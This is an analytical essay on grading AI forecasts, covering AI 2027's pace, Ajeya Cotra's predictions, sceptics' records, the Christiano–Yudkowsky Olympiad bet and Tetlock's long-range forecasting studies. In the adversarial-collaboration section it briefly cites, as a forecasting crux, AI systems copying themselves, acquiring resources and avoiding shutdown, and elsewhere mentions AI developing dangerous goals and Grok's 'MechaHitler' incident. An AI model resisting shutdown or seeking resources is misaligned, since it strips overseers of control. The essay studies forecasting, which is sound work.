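*AI 2027* is easier to grade than most public predictions because it gives dates and numbers for many of the events in its scenario. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project compared those numbers with what had happened and concluded that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

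A simple way to compute a pace is to take some level that the world has reached and compare how long the scenario and the world took to get there:

$$\text{pace} = \frac{\text{time taken in the scenario}}{\text{time taken in reality}}$$

In *AI 2027*, the leading AI company reaches a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI reached it in October. Counting from April 2025, when the scenario came out, this took six months instead of the predicted two, or about 0.33 times the predicted pace. Counting from January, it took nine months instead of five, or 0.56 times the predicted pace, so graders need to fix the starting date in advance.

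| Prediction | In *AI 2027* | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead over rival companies, late 2025 | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The 65% also depends on the averaging method. To their credit, the authors chose the less flattering one, averaging first within categories such as revenue and computing power, and got between 58% and 66%. Averaging over the individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of the 15 predictions are about computing power, which the authors consider less central.

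The choice greatly changes the forecast. In *AI 2027*, AI systems go from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that transition would begin in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. It would begin around April 2028 at 58%, and around May 2027 at 84%.

#### Changes after publication

AI 2027 contained an error in its graph of METR's 80% time horizon. Progress by early 2026 was 0.66 times as fast as the published curve, but 1.04 times as fast as the curve the model should have produced. A fair grader would use 0.66, because readers in April 2025 could see only the published curve. The 1.04 figure is still useful for judging the model.

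A similar problem affects "uplift", the speed-up that AI gives to AI research. The AI Futures Project explained that *AI 2027* came out before METR published a trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down. The group then lowered its estimate of what uplift had been in early 2025, so its estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start of that year.

Suppose they had forecast that uplift would rise from 1.2 to 1.4, but now believe it rose from 1.0 to 1.2. Progress is zero if measured from the published starting point of 1.2, but exactly on pace if measured from the revised one of 1.0. In a reply to an outside assessment on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the authors said this revision was the main reason their 17% figure for uplift was so low.

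*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) graded the scenario again and put the pace at 70% to 90%, using 75% for its forecasts. This pace is faster than in the earlier grading, but the two results aren't comparable because the update removed old predictions, including the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, when SWE-bench Verified was one of the clearest misses. Removing expired predictions makes sense for estimating the current pace, but judging the forecasters requires keeping the misses.

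In the same update, the authors call public concern about AI their biggest error and wonder whether they should have chosen a different measure. A different one may have been better, since only a few people in any poll name technology as the country's top problem. But forecasters are much more likely to question a measure when it makes them look wrong. The authors also acknowledge that China had not yet centralised its AI projects, which the scenario predicted for mid-2026, and that leading companies probably hadn't reached the predicted level of security.

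They judged most of the scenario's descriptive passages to be on track, though these are harder to grade. They acknowledged that one passage, on how companies train chatbots to follow a written list of rules, was already true when they published it, so it should earn no credit. Another said that AI systems in ordinary use would no longer misbehave as badly as some had in 2023 and 2024, excluding incidents that users provoked. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", but they found it unclear how far this incident counted, so the prediction seems ungradable.

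#### Whose forecast was it?

Grading *AI 2027* is different from grading its authors. Lifland said on AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at its level of detail, and that its overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

Lifland expected slower progress than the scenario describes. In the scenario, a "superhuman coder" arrives in March 2027. This is an AI that does any programming task as well as a top company's best engineer, but faster and more cheaply. Lifland's median forecast for it was 2030. Stretching the scenario evenly to fit that date gives slightly under 40% of the scenario's pace. Actual progress, at 65% of that pace, was slower than in the scenario but faster than Lifland's forecast implied. This comparison is rough, since benchmark scores and revenue needn't rise in proportion to progress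 toward a superhuman coder.

Kokotajlo also made an earlier forecast, "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year account of AI's next five years that he published in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that he "got it all right", then lists exceptions. He expected American restrictions on chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI's first victories over people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both came in late 2022. The wave of AI propaganda he expected didn't arrive. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, is also a co-author of *AI 2027*. The 2021 essay was probably an excellent forecast, but to show this, someone outside the project would have to grade all its claims.

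### Ajeya Cotra's scorecard

Cotra gave her forecasts for 2025 on 13 December 2024 in the AI Digest survey, so she neither wrote the questions nor graded the answers. She reports on Planned Obsolescence that she expected too much progress on nearly every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, because she answered about a week before OpenAI announced o3. She forecast revenue of about $17 billion, far below the actual figure of about $30.5 billion.

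She first thought she had misread the revenue question as asking for total sales over the year, which did turn out to be close to $17 billion, and so could have counted the forecast as a success. But she realised that she had multiplied the organisers' starting figure, about $4.5 billion, by the growth she expected, so she kept it as a miss. Her best guess is that the starting figure was too low. If the correct figure was about $6.4 billion, as a friend told her, that would explain about half of her error.

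For the end of 2026 she published medians and ranges:

| Measure | Median | 20th to 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Longest 50% time horizon from METR | 24 hours | 15 hours to more than METR can measure |
| Highest Epoch Capabilities Index score | 169 | |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $110 billion | $60 billion to $300 billion |
| Share of Americans naming technology as the top problem | 2% | 1% to 7% |
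| Share optimistic about AI minus share pessimistic | +4 points | −10 to +8 points |

The index forecast almost exactly matches the trend, because the record was 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year. If the result is 169, Cotra will have been right, but so will anyone who simply extended the trend. On revenue, she describes $110 billion as roughly a fivefold increase, but it is 3.6 times the baseline of $30.5 billion, and a fivefold increase would be about $153 billion. A grader should use the dollar figure, because she stated it as her median.

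#### Ten tasks, scored early

Cotra also named five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of 2026, and five harder ones to which she gave about 20%. In *Hurtling through 2026*, she assessed them as of 13 August:

| Area | Easier task | Status | Harder task | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Pokémon, as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | *Slay the Spire 2*, as well as a top player | Not done |
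| Logistics | A child's birthday party | Unclear | A wedding with 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | A coherent four-minute short | Close | A film that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
| Making games | A simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | A game as good as a named favourite | Not done |
| Mathematics | The hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done | A paper fit for a top journal | Disputed |

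The dispute over the paper came from Cotra's wording. AI systems had proved or disproved more than a dozen open conjectures, but some readers doubted that the systems could explain the results well enough to write the paper. If AI completes four of the easier tasks and none of the others by the end of the year, Cotra's Brier score would be 0.10, or 0.16 if the paper also counts. Either score would be good, but the decision to count the paper would account for more than a third of the higher one.

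Cotra concluded that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. Part of that difference could come from checking in August, since early scoring favours people who expected fast progress, as it did on the XPT's Olympiad question. She also notes that tasks that are easy to specify tend to be easier for AI.

Two AI models, Fable and Sol, did much of the checking. They gave different answers about the birthday party. Fable's answer was that it had probably happened somewhere without anyone documenting it. Using AI models saves time, but the grading wasn't blind, because the models had access to Cotra's predictions.

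Her wording also changed between January and August. In the January version on the Effective Altruism Forum, the AI had to match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2*. The August post quotes a version in which the top player has played the game for only 50 hours. AI falls short of both standards, so the verdict is the same, but a grader should work from a saved copy of the original.

Cotra gave low probabilities to her most alarming predictions for the end of 2026. She gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research and a 0.5% chance that people would permanently lose control of some AI systems, so if neither happens, the result will match what she expected.

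### Sceptics

Most well-known AI sceptics doubt that progress will be fast, but they don't always think the risk is low. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has argued for years that language models are unreliable, has also urged governments to regulate AI.

Marcus was clearly right in predicting, for 2025, that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks he had agreed on with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who expects much faster progress. Jessica Taylor judged the prediction correct in *2025 in AI predictions*, and thought AI might have managed one of the tasks, which tested reading comprehension. Marcus also said he "wouldn't be shocked" if AI reliably solved none of them. That might mean a probability anywhere from 10% to 50%, so he earns little credit for it whether or not AI solved any.

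His was the only fully correct prediction among the 12 about 2025 that Taylor graded. Nine were wrong because AI progressed more slowly than predicted. Elon Musk thought AI would probably be smarter than any single human, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in the spring that it would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Brundage expected AI to be capable of causing an incident with hundreds of deaths or billions of dollars in damage.

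These results appear to favour sceptics, but Taylor calls her list a convenience sample and warns about selection. People who expect striking changes in the next year are more likely to publish predictions, while sceptics who expect little change often don't bother. Anyone who simply assumed no change would also have made Marcus's correct prediction, so the grader needs to know how likely other people thought it was that AI would solve five of the tasks.

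Taylor's own prediction missed in the opposite direction. In 2023 she posed a word puzzle that required an AI to write 20 words with certain patterns of repetition. She thought AI might solve that exact puzzle by 2025 but would probably still fail at something similar that people find easy. She graded her prediction as wrong and said she had underestimated progress, especially from reasoning models.

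Taylor knew who had made each prediction, and some of her verdicts depend on interpretation. She called Amodei's forecast false "in the relevant sense" because she doesn't think the number of lines AI writes is a relevant measure. That view is reasonable, but "90 percent of the code" can also naturally be read as 90 percent of the lines. A grader who had fixed the meaning in March 2025 could have avoided the argument.

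In January 2022, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the best-known wrong prediction by a sceptic. He said on Lex Fridman's podcast that no system trained only on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would ever learn that an object on a table moves along with the table when you push it. GPT-4 could answer such questions a year later, as the AI writer Leopold Aschenbrenner pointed out, and a single success is enough to refute "never". But LeCun's opponents chose this example, so it is no better evidence of his overall record than the admirer's five quotations were in the invented list. His broader view, that language models won't lead to human-level intelligence, has no deadline and can't yet be graded.

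Some people who later built advanced systems also expected slow progress. In 2021, Steinhardt asked his student Alexander Wei to forecast the best MATH score by July 2025. Wei predicted 30% and thought everyone else was too optimistic, but the record had reached 94.8% by January 2025. Wei recalled this in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025), when he announced that an OpenAI model he had worked on had reached the gold-medal standard.

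Sceptics have also made predictions about later years, some of which will be easier to grade than others. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), which argues that *AI 2027* is far off, registers predictions publicly so that they can be credited later. One is that "nothing particularly scary happens" by the end of 2027, and people will disagree about whether it came true whatever happens. Guive Assadi gives less than a 30% chance that American unemployment will stay above 10% for any six months in the next five years. This forecast will be easier to grade because it has a threshold, a deadline and a probability, and an official statistic will settle it.

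Predictions of fast progress should also stay ungraded until their deadlines. The two-year scorecard *Situational Awareness* (2026), which assesses Aschenbrenner's essay of the same name, leaves his claim about human-level AI by 2027 "open" because 18 months remained. Neither his supporters nor his critics should count it as a success or a failure yet.

### Two safety researchers and one gold medal

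In November 2021 Yudkowsky argued about the future of AI with Paul Christiano, a fellow AI safety researcher who had led work at OpenAI on making AI systems do what people intend. Christiano expected AI to improve fairly smoothly, while Yudkowsky expected more surprises. To test this within a few years, they decided to predict how AI would do at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO).

In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an 8% chance that an AI would earn a gold medal at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025, under contest time limits. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, which Christiano treated as exactly 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem.

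In July 2025 Google and OpenAI both announced models that had solved the first five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Christiano confirmed that he had lost.

Yudkowsky's Brier score was 0.71 and Christiano's was 0.85. Both scores are poor because both men thought an AI was unlikely to win gold. Yudkowsky's log score was 0.69 better than Christiano's because he had given gold twice the probability, a difference Christiano had called one bit of credit. If no AI had won gold, Christiano's log score would have been better by about an eighth as much.

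Both forecasts did worse than a market price from the same date. When the play-money site Manifold opened a question on the bet in early 2022, one trader pushed the price down from 58% to 40%. A forecast of 40% would have scored 0.36, though that price reflected very few traders. Christiano's figure was close to the 8.6% that experts gave in the XPT later that year, and well above the superforecasters' 2.3%.

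#### Why they differed

Christiano's first reaction was that gold was well over five years away. He planned to extend the trend in scores on existing theorem-proving tests, and those scores were still low. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be surprised by a burst of results in 2023 and gold in 2024, because trends in a neglected field can break as soon as someone makes a serious effort.

Christiano then raised his estimate after looking at past problems and at how many points a gold medal took. His reasoning is in the comments on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He thought gold would most likely come from a traditional theorem-proving program in an easy year, because such programs might handle geometry and certain kinds of equations. He doubted that a language model could solve hard problems in combinatorics, which often need a new idea.

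In the same comments, written before the result, he suggested that he had made the common mistake of overrating how hard tasks are in a field one knows well. He had competed in the Olympiad himself. He also thought that wanting to stay consistent with his first reaction had kept his final figure low, but he put more weight on the fact that progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

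The result also depended partly on that year's problems. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. If the exam had included one more very hard problem, both companies might have missed gold, in which case Christiano would have won.

Christiano stated in advance how the result would change his mind, which very few forecasters do. If AI won gold, he would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very rapid jump in AI's abilities, from 30% to 50%. He also listed what the bet could not test, including his view that progress is smooth in areas where many people are investing.

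On this question, Yudkowsky gave nearly twice the probability that XPT experts did, while Christiano gave about the same probability as the experts. A study comparing safety researchers with experts would therefore get a different result depending on which of the two it used, so "the concerned" can't be treated as a single forecaster.

### Bets as evidence

A bet makes people fix terms, and they lose something if they are wrong. It also reveals a limit on each person's probability. If someone stakes *a* to win *b*, the bet is worth taking only if they think their chance of winning is above

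$$\frac{a}{a+b}$$

Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Mechanize, has a bet with the mathematician Daniel Litt. According to Taylor, Besiroglu wins if within five years AI can produce number-theory papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a top mathematics journal, for $100,000 or less each. He stakes $1 for every $3 he could win, so he needs only a 25% chance of winning to break even.

The odds of the bet reveal more about the two forecasts than the size of the stake does, but they show only whether each person puts AI's chance above or below 25%. Besiroglu could therefore take the bet while expecting to lose it, and Litt could accept it while giving AI a 24% chance. People who read only that a believer has bet a sceptic may imagine a much wider disagreement.

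In another bet on Taylor's list, Michael Druggan and an X user called Ludwig each staked $1,000 on whether AI will have produced any interesting mathematical research by the end of 2030, when Litt will decide the result. Equal stakes put the break-even point at 50%, which shows the two men's disagreement more clearly. But what counts as "interesting" depends on Litt's taste as a mathematician, and he has money on a closely related question.

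*I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes an Olympiad bet with tighter terms, in which Michael Vassar took the other side. The two bettors borrowed most of their conditions from a Metaculus question, agreed that the AI's developer could keep its code private, and named the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz to settle disputes. The exception for private code mattered because both 2025 results came from unreleased company models, so without it the author could have lost the bet despite being right about AI's abilities.

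Bets are poorly suited to the largest disagreements, such as whether AI will soon transform the economy. Anyone who expects that has little reason to lock money away for years, and may prefer to borrow. One reader of Cotra's predictions offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines, but asked whether any bet could suit them both, since he could invest the money and she could take out a loan instead.

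Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed a bet on whether the world economy would double within some four-year period before AI ended the world. Yudkowsky thought such a doubling was more likely on Christiano's view than on his own. Christiano was willing to bet but couldn't find satisfying terms, because Yudkowsky would rarely be able to collect until the world was about to end.

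## What short-run accuracy says about the dispute over AI risk

Christiano and Yudkowsky found no good way to bet on whether AI would end the world, though they could bet on whether it would win a mathematics medal. The wider dispute over AI risk has the same difficulty, so people on both sides cite forecasting records on questions that have already been resolved.

Their reasoning has three steps. Someone who predicts benchmark scores well probably understands how fast AI is improving. That understanding should help them judge how dangerous AI will become. And whatever makes a person accurate one year ahead should still help somewhat several decades ahead. If all three steps hold, estimates of long-run risk should get more weight when they come from people who have predicted benchmarks well.

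The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his co-authors argue in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski et al., 2024) that anyone who gives the best forecasters' records no weight at all must be certain that some break with the past has made those records worthless, and that people with such absolute views tend to forecast badly. *Improving judgments of existential risk*, a proposal for new forecasting tournaments, recommends that organisers keep holding people to account for short-run accuracy while trying new ways to advance long-run debates that would otherwise stall.

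People have used this reasoning against the concerned side. In the comments on a Forecasting Research Institute study, one reader wrote that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that when one fails to persuade smart people with a good predictive record, that is a very strong sign it isn't an exception. The reader added that superforecasters have little to lose by admitting a mistake, while AI safety researchers may be some of the most important people in history if they are right.

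But the concerned side can make the same argument from a different record. The XPT's experts were more worried about AI than its superforecasters, and they were also more accurate on all four AI questions. The principle that accurate people deserve more trust doesn't settle whether to judge people by their record on geopolitics or on benchmarks.

### Two readings of the same score

Epoch AI noted that Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil interpret benchmarks differently, so they could agree on next year's scores and still disagree by decades about when human-level AI will arrive.

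Suppose two people with views like theirs both forecast that the best system will score 85% on a software benchmark in a year, with the same range of uncertainty. One thinks such a system will be close to doing a programmer's job. The other thinks the job consists mostly of things the benchmark leaves out, such as deciding what to build and coordinating with colleagues. Because their forecasts are identical, they will be rated equally accurate whatever happens. Even if they made identical forecasts on a thousand such questions, the results would give an observer no reason to prefer either person's timeline.

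In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts than those who didn't, so the two groups disagreed at least partly about the pace of progress. Benchmark results can help resolve that part of the disagreement.

Forecasting questions about what AI does outside tests would give better evidence on the rest of the dispute. Epoch AI thinks the survey's respondents did worse on these questions partly because they had fewer good data to extrapolate from, and suggests collecting more. Respondents greatly underestimated revenue, which is a problem for anyone who thinks benchmark gains have little practical value. But this error doesn't clearly favour early or late dates for human-level AI, since Epoch AI thinks revenue grew faster than people on either side would have predicted.

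Better definitions would remove some of the disagreement, because people who forecast "AGI" may mean a technical ability, its widespread use or a transformed society. But Sarma and colleagues say that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. This is an observation rather than a measurement, and language models mostly drafted the report under human direction. The observation does fit the case of Lifland and Erdil.

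### How far news about progress can move risk estimates

Even if benchmarks perfectly predicted how capable AI will become, people could still disagree about whether capable AI will cause a catastrophe. In an invented example, the concerned side gives fast progress a 70% chance, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% if progress is fast and 2% if it isn't. The sceptical side gives fast progress a 30% chance, and puts the risk at 1% if progress is fast and 0.1% if it isn't. If both sides became certain that progress would be fast, they would still put the risk at 20% and 1%.

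Each side's overall estimate is an average over the two cases:

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = P(\text{fast}) \times P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{fast}) + P(\text{slow}) \times P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{slow})$$

For the concerned side this is 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 2%, or 14.6%. For the sceptical side it is 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 0.1%, or 0.37%.

| What both sides know | Concerned | Sceptical | Ratio | Difference |
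|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 14.6% | 0.37% | 39 | 14.2 points |
| Progress is fast | 20% | 1% | 20 | 19 points |
| Progress is slow | 2% | 0.1% | 20 | 1.9 points |

If both sides learned that progress is fast, they would no longer disagree about its pace, but the ratio of their risk estimates would fall only from about 39 to 20. The difference in percentage points would grow, because both sides would become more worried and the concerned side's estimate would rise by more.

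The observer might also change how much she trusts each side. Suppose she starts out trusting both equally. The concerned side gave fast progress a 70% chance and the sceptical side gave it 30%, so after seeing fast progress she should weight their views of the pace 7 to 3 in favour of the concerned side. If she applies the same weights to their views of the danger, her estimate of catastrophe becomes 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 1%, or 14.3%. If she still trusts them equally about the danger, the estimate is 10.5%.

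Which figure she should use depends on how closely the two beliefs go together. If the people who expect fast progress are exactly the people who think it very dangerous, she should use 14.3%, because evidence for one belief is then evidence for the other. But Gary Marcus doubts that progress will be fast and still wants governments to regulate AI, while many people who build AI expect fast progress and welcome it. The more often people hold one belief without the other, the closer she should stay to 10.5%.

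### An adversarial collaboration on AI risk

The 22-person project that Ezra Karger described in his interview was an attempt to find near-term questions that would do better than this. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree design a study together. The institute ran it in April and May 2023 and published its report, "Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk", in March 2024. A journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, followed in 2025.

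The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* defines its two groups of 11 people by how much risk they said AI poses. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. Everyone in the concerned group was a domain expert, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, or by others in the effective altruism movement. Stated risk and expertise therefore overlap almost completely, so the results can't show which of them explains a difference between the groups.

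The question was about existential catastrophe, a narrower category than catastrophe as the XPT defined it. As Matthews (2024) explained in Vox, it covered extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept the population below a million or world output below $1 trillion.

Participants had eight weeks to read, forecast and argue, in writing and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate for 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's went from 25% to 20%. Many of those who changed their estimates didn't attribute the change to the project's arguments. Lack of understanding doesn't seem to explain the stalemate, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. However, one reader complained that the sceptics' summary left out the first point on the concerned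 group's own list, that survival requires many things to go right.

#### The best near-term question

Participants proposed questions, which the institute calls cruxes, whose answers might change their forecasts for 2100. Most would be settled by 2030. The institute then asked people how likely each outcome was and what they would believe once they knew it, to estimate how much each question would narrow the disagreement.

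On average, one of the best questions would close about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points for the median pair of participants. The institute cautions that it is hard to say whether 5% is small for such a question, because it knew of no earlier project that had used these measures on AI.

One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger said that the sceptics gave this a chance of around 1%, and that such a finding would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. A 1% chance of a 1% estimate contributes only 0.01 percentage points to their current 0.1%, so if they are consistent, a "no" should lower their estimate only to about 0.09%. Although a "yes" would change their estimate tenfold, they expected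 to learn almost nothing from the question because they were nearly sure the answer would be "no".

The 5% figure is an average over outcomes, so something that happens before 2030 could still matter. The institute couldn't estimate the combined effect of several surprises because it didn't know how the questions were related. It also points out that if one likely event could settle a disagreement this large, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

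The result is more discouraging for benchmark contests. Progress in many AI capabilities and near-term economic effects were weak cruxes. The concerned group cared more about progress in aligning AI with human intentions, while the sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and real cases of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. An organiser who wants forecasts that bear on the dispute would do better to ask about those topics.

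#### What the two groups disagreed about

Both groups put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 near 90%, as Karger's figures showed. They differed on how soon AI would far exceed human abilities in everything that matters, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The median concerned participant thought AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic said 2450.

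The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, to a wider set of bad outcomes that included extinction, a loss of at least half the population, and very low human wellbeing. A constant yearly risk that adds up to 0.12% by 2100 would add up to only about 1.5% over a thousand years. The sceptics must therefore expect the yearly risk to rise a great deal after 2100, or think that most of the 30% comes from outcomes short of existential catastrophe, and benchmark scores in 2025 can't test either view.

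The groups also reasoned differently. Sceptics started from the idea that the world usually changes slowly. Concerned participants started from cases in which a more intelligent species arrived and others died out, and they were readier to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. One reader asked whether they reason this way about everything or only about AI, since doing so only about AI may be special pleading. An organiser could measure how much weight people give to multi-step arguments on many subjects, and check whether those who give them more weight forecast better or worse. This could be a better way than benchmark scores to judge whether short-run records justify trust in long-run forecasts. The institute lists something similar among its ideas for later research.

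Most of the cruxes resolve in 2030, and the organisers will then know which group forecast them better. It is still an open question how much that result should change anyone's trust in either group's estimate for 2100.

### From one year to several decades

The dispute over AI risk is about outcomes by 2100, 75 years beyond even a perfect forecast of 2025 benchmarks. Open Philanthropy's *How feasible is long-range forecasting* examined past forecasting exercises for evidence of how accuracy holds up over ten years or more. It was hard to learn much from them, because the forecasts were often too vague to grade and few had probabilities attached. Superforecasters' results on questions over shorter periods are at least compatible with accuracy declining "fairly slowly" at longer range, but according to the write-up, we can't know.

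Tetlock's long-range study is some of the best direct evidence. In 1988 and 1997 he asked people to forecast events over the next five, ten and 25 years, and the last outcomes were known in 2022. He asked which countries would openly become nuclear powers and, in 1997 only, which borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. Tetlock and colleagues classed people as specialists mainly if the subject was central to their careers, and the rest as educated generalists.

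Specialists were clearly more accurate than generalists on nuclear weapons, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. They had no advantage on borders, where they scored 0.097 and generalists scored 0.092. Both groups had more trouble with borders, and as forecasts reached further ahead, their errors grew about two and a half times as fast on borders as on nuclear weapons.

A later reply to commentators, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, measures how well forecasters distinguished events that happened from events that didn't. For nuclear proliferation, the score is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a country that became a nuclear power than to one that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Between the five-year and 25-year forecasts, specialists' scores fell only from 0.98 to 0.97, and generalists' from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, the score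 fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

This gives some support to the view that accuracy carries over. The group that was more accurate at five years was still more accurate at 25, and its accuracy had fallen less. Tetlock and colleagues extrapolated the trend and estimated that nuclear specialists forecasting a century ahead would still easily beat a forecast of 50% on everything. But that is a low bar, and the extrapolation is based on only three time spans.

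The evidence is also thin. Thirteen people made forecasts in 1988, four of them specialists, and 34 did in 1997. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, so the specialists' success depends on three countries. They spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and his team does not claim that the results apply to the future in general.

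#### Why AI may be a harder case

The political scientist Daniel Treisman, one of the commentators, suggests that specialists do better when causes are regular enough to learn but not so regular that they are obvious to everyone. A country needs certain materials, skills and motives to build a nuclear bomb, and specialists knew which countries had them. Borders change for too many different reasons for specialists to learn a pattern.

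Benchmark scores seem to be near the regular end of the spectrum, since a simple trend often predicts them well. An AI catastrophe is at the other end, with no past cases to learn from. On Treisman's account, skill at predicting one would be a poor guide to skill at predicting the other. Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that even skilled forecasters are limited in how well they can predict rare or unprecedented events.

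Tetlock's 1997 question on nuclear war is closer to the AI dispute than his questions on bombs and borders. The nuclear specialists gave an 11% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years, and the generalists gave 18%. No one did, so the specialists scored better. But the two groups gave almost the same chance over 100 years, 40% and 42%, so favoring the specialists for their better 25-year record would barely change the estimate for 2097.

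The specialists' lead also depended on there being no nuclear war. If one had broken out before 2007, their average Brier score on the question would have been 0.85, worse than the generalists' 0.73. People who give rare disasters a low probability have the better record until one happens. This applies to the AI sceptics' record on catastrophe, so a few years without one can do little to show that they are right.

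Tetlock and colleagues use a standard formula for how a constant yearly risk *f* adds up over *T* years:

$$P = 1 - (1 - f)^T$$

A 0.3% annual risk of catastrophe comes to about 20% over the 74 years from 2027 to 2100. Someone who believes this would put the chance of ten years without a catastrophe at 97%, while someone who thinks the risk is negligible would put it at nearly 100%. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore favour the sceptic's view by only about 1.03 to 1. The ratio would be larger if the first person expected most of the danger in those ten years.

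His answer form would be too coarse for a similar study about AI. People had to choose from 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, and 65% of all the answers were zero. The sceptics' 0.1% and a forecast of 4% would both be recorded as 0%.

### Skill or a standing lean

Forecasters can also be accurate for reasons unrelated to their judgement of particular cases. Suppose one person always forecasts that a benchmark will finish ten points above its trend. Another studies each benchmark and correctly predicts whether it will finish above or below trend, but predicts only half the gap. The table shows how far five invented benchmarks finish above or below trend in two years, and how well each person does.

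| | A | B | C | D | E | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fast year: result** | +14 | +10 | +12 | +6 | +8 | |
| Always says +10 | +10 | +10 | +10 | +10 | +10 | 2.4 points |
| Studies each benchmark | +7 | +5 | +6 | +3 | +4 | 5.0 points |
| **Slow year: result** | +4 | −8 | +2 | −10 | −2 | |
| Always says +10 | +10 | +10 | +10 | +10 | +10 | 12.8 points |
| Studies each benchmark | +2 | −4 | +1 | −5 | −1 | 2.6 points |

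In the fast year, the person who always says +10 wins easily without knowing anything about the benchmarks, because progress happened to match their constant bias toward high forecasts. Anyone judging by that year alone would mistake this for skill.

The fast year's results already contain a clue. For any set of numeric forecasts, the average squared error has two parts:

$$\text{average squared error} = (\text{average error})^2 + \text{variance of the errors}$$

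The average error here is signed, so guesses that are too high cancel guesses that are too low. In the fast year, the person with the lean has an average error of zero and a variance of 8. The careful person's forecasts are five points too low on average, which adds 25 to the mean squared error, but their variance is only 2. Careful study gave that person a much better idea of which benchmarks would rise most, but their forecasts were too cautious overall for this to show in the mean squared error.

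But an organiser shouldn't simply discard the average error. Whether AI will keep beating its trends is a large part of what people disagree about, and someone who expected it to for good reasons deserves credit. Several years of results would help show whether the reasons were good. Someone who understands the pace of progress should expect less of it in slow years, which the person in the example doesn't do.

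Asking which of two benchmarks will beat its trend by more would reveal a forecaster's general bias sooner. A person who adds ten points to every trend has no basis for choosing between them. The careful person would get all ten possible pairs right in either year. Questions from other fields, such as the XPT's climate questions, would also help, as would a mix of questions about benchmarks and possible harms.

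Tetlock and colleagues propose that the two sides take turns nominating questions they expect the other to get wrong. For AI, safety researchers could choose benchmarks on which they expect rapid gains and sceptics expect little progress, and sceptics could choose predicted harms that they think won't happen. Forecasters who tend to predict change, or tend to predict none, should then be wrong about as often as they are right. That balance is hard to achieve when one organiser writes every question.

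The nuclear forecasts show what passing such a test looks like. Tetlock's team had suspected that specialists would exaggerate the danger in their own subject, which would have made them look good whenever a country did build a bomb. The average 25-year forecasts suggest otherwise:

| | Declared nuclear power within 25 years? | Specialists | Generalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Yes | 75% | 54% |
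| North Korea | Yes | 72% | 52% |
| Pakistan | Yes | 71% | 51% |
| Iran | No | 52% | 46% |
| Iraq | No | 37% | 49% |
| Saudi Arabia | No | 6% | 14% |
| Taiwan | No | 1% | 7% |

Specialists gave higher probabilities than generalists for the three countries that went ahead and lower ones for most that didn't. Across all three time spans, 23% of specialists' forecasts above 50% were false alarms (15 of 66), compared with 45% of generalists' (37 of 83). No one has published a comparable table for safety researchers that includes benchmarks or harms that surprised people in both directions.

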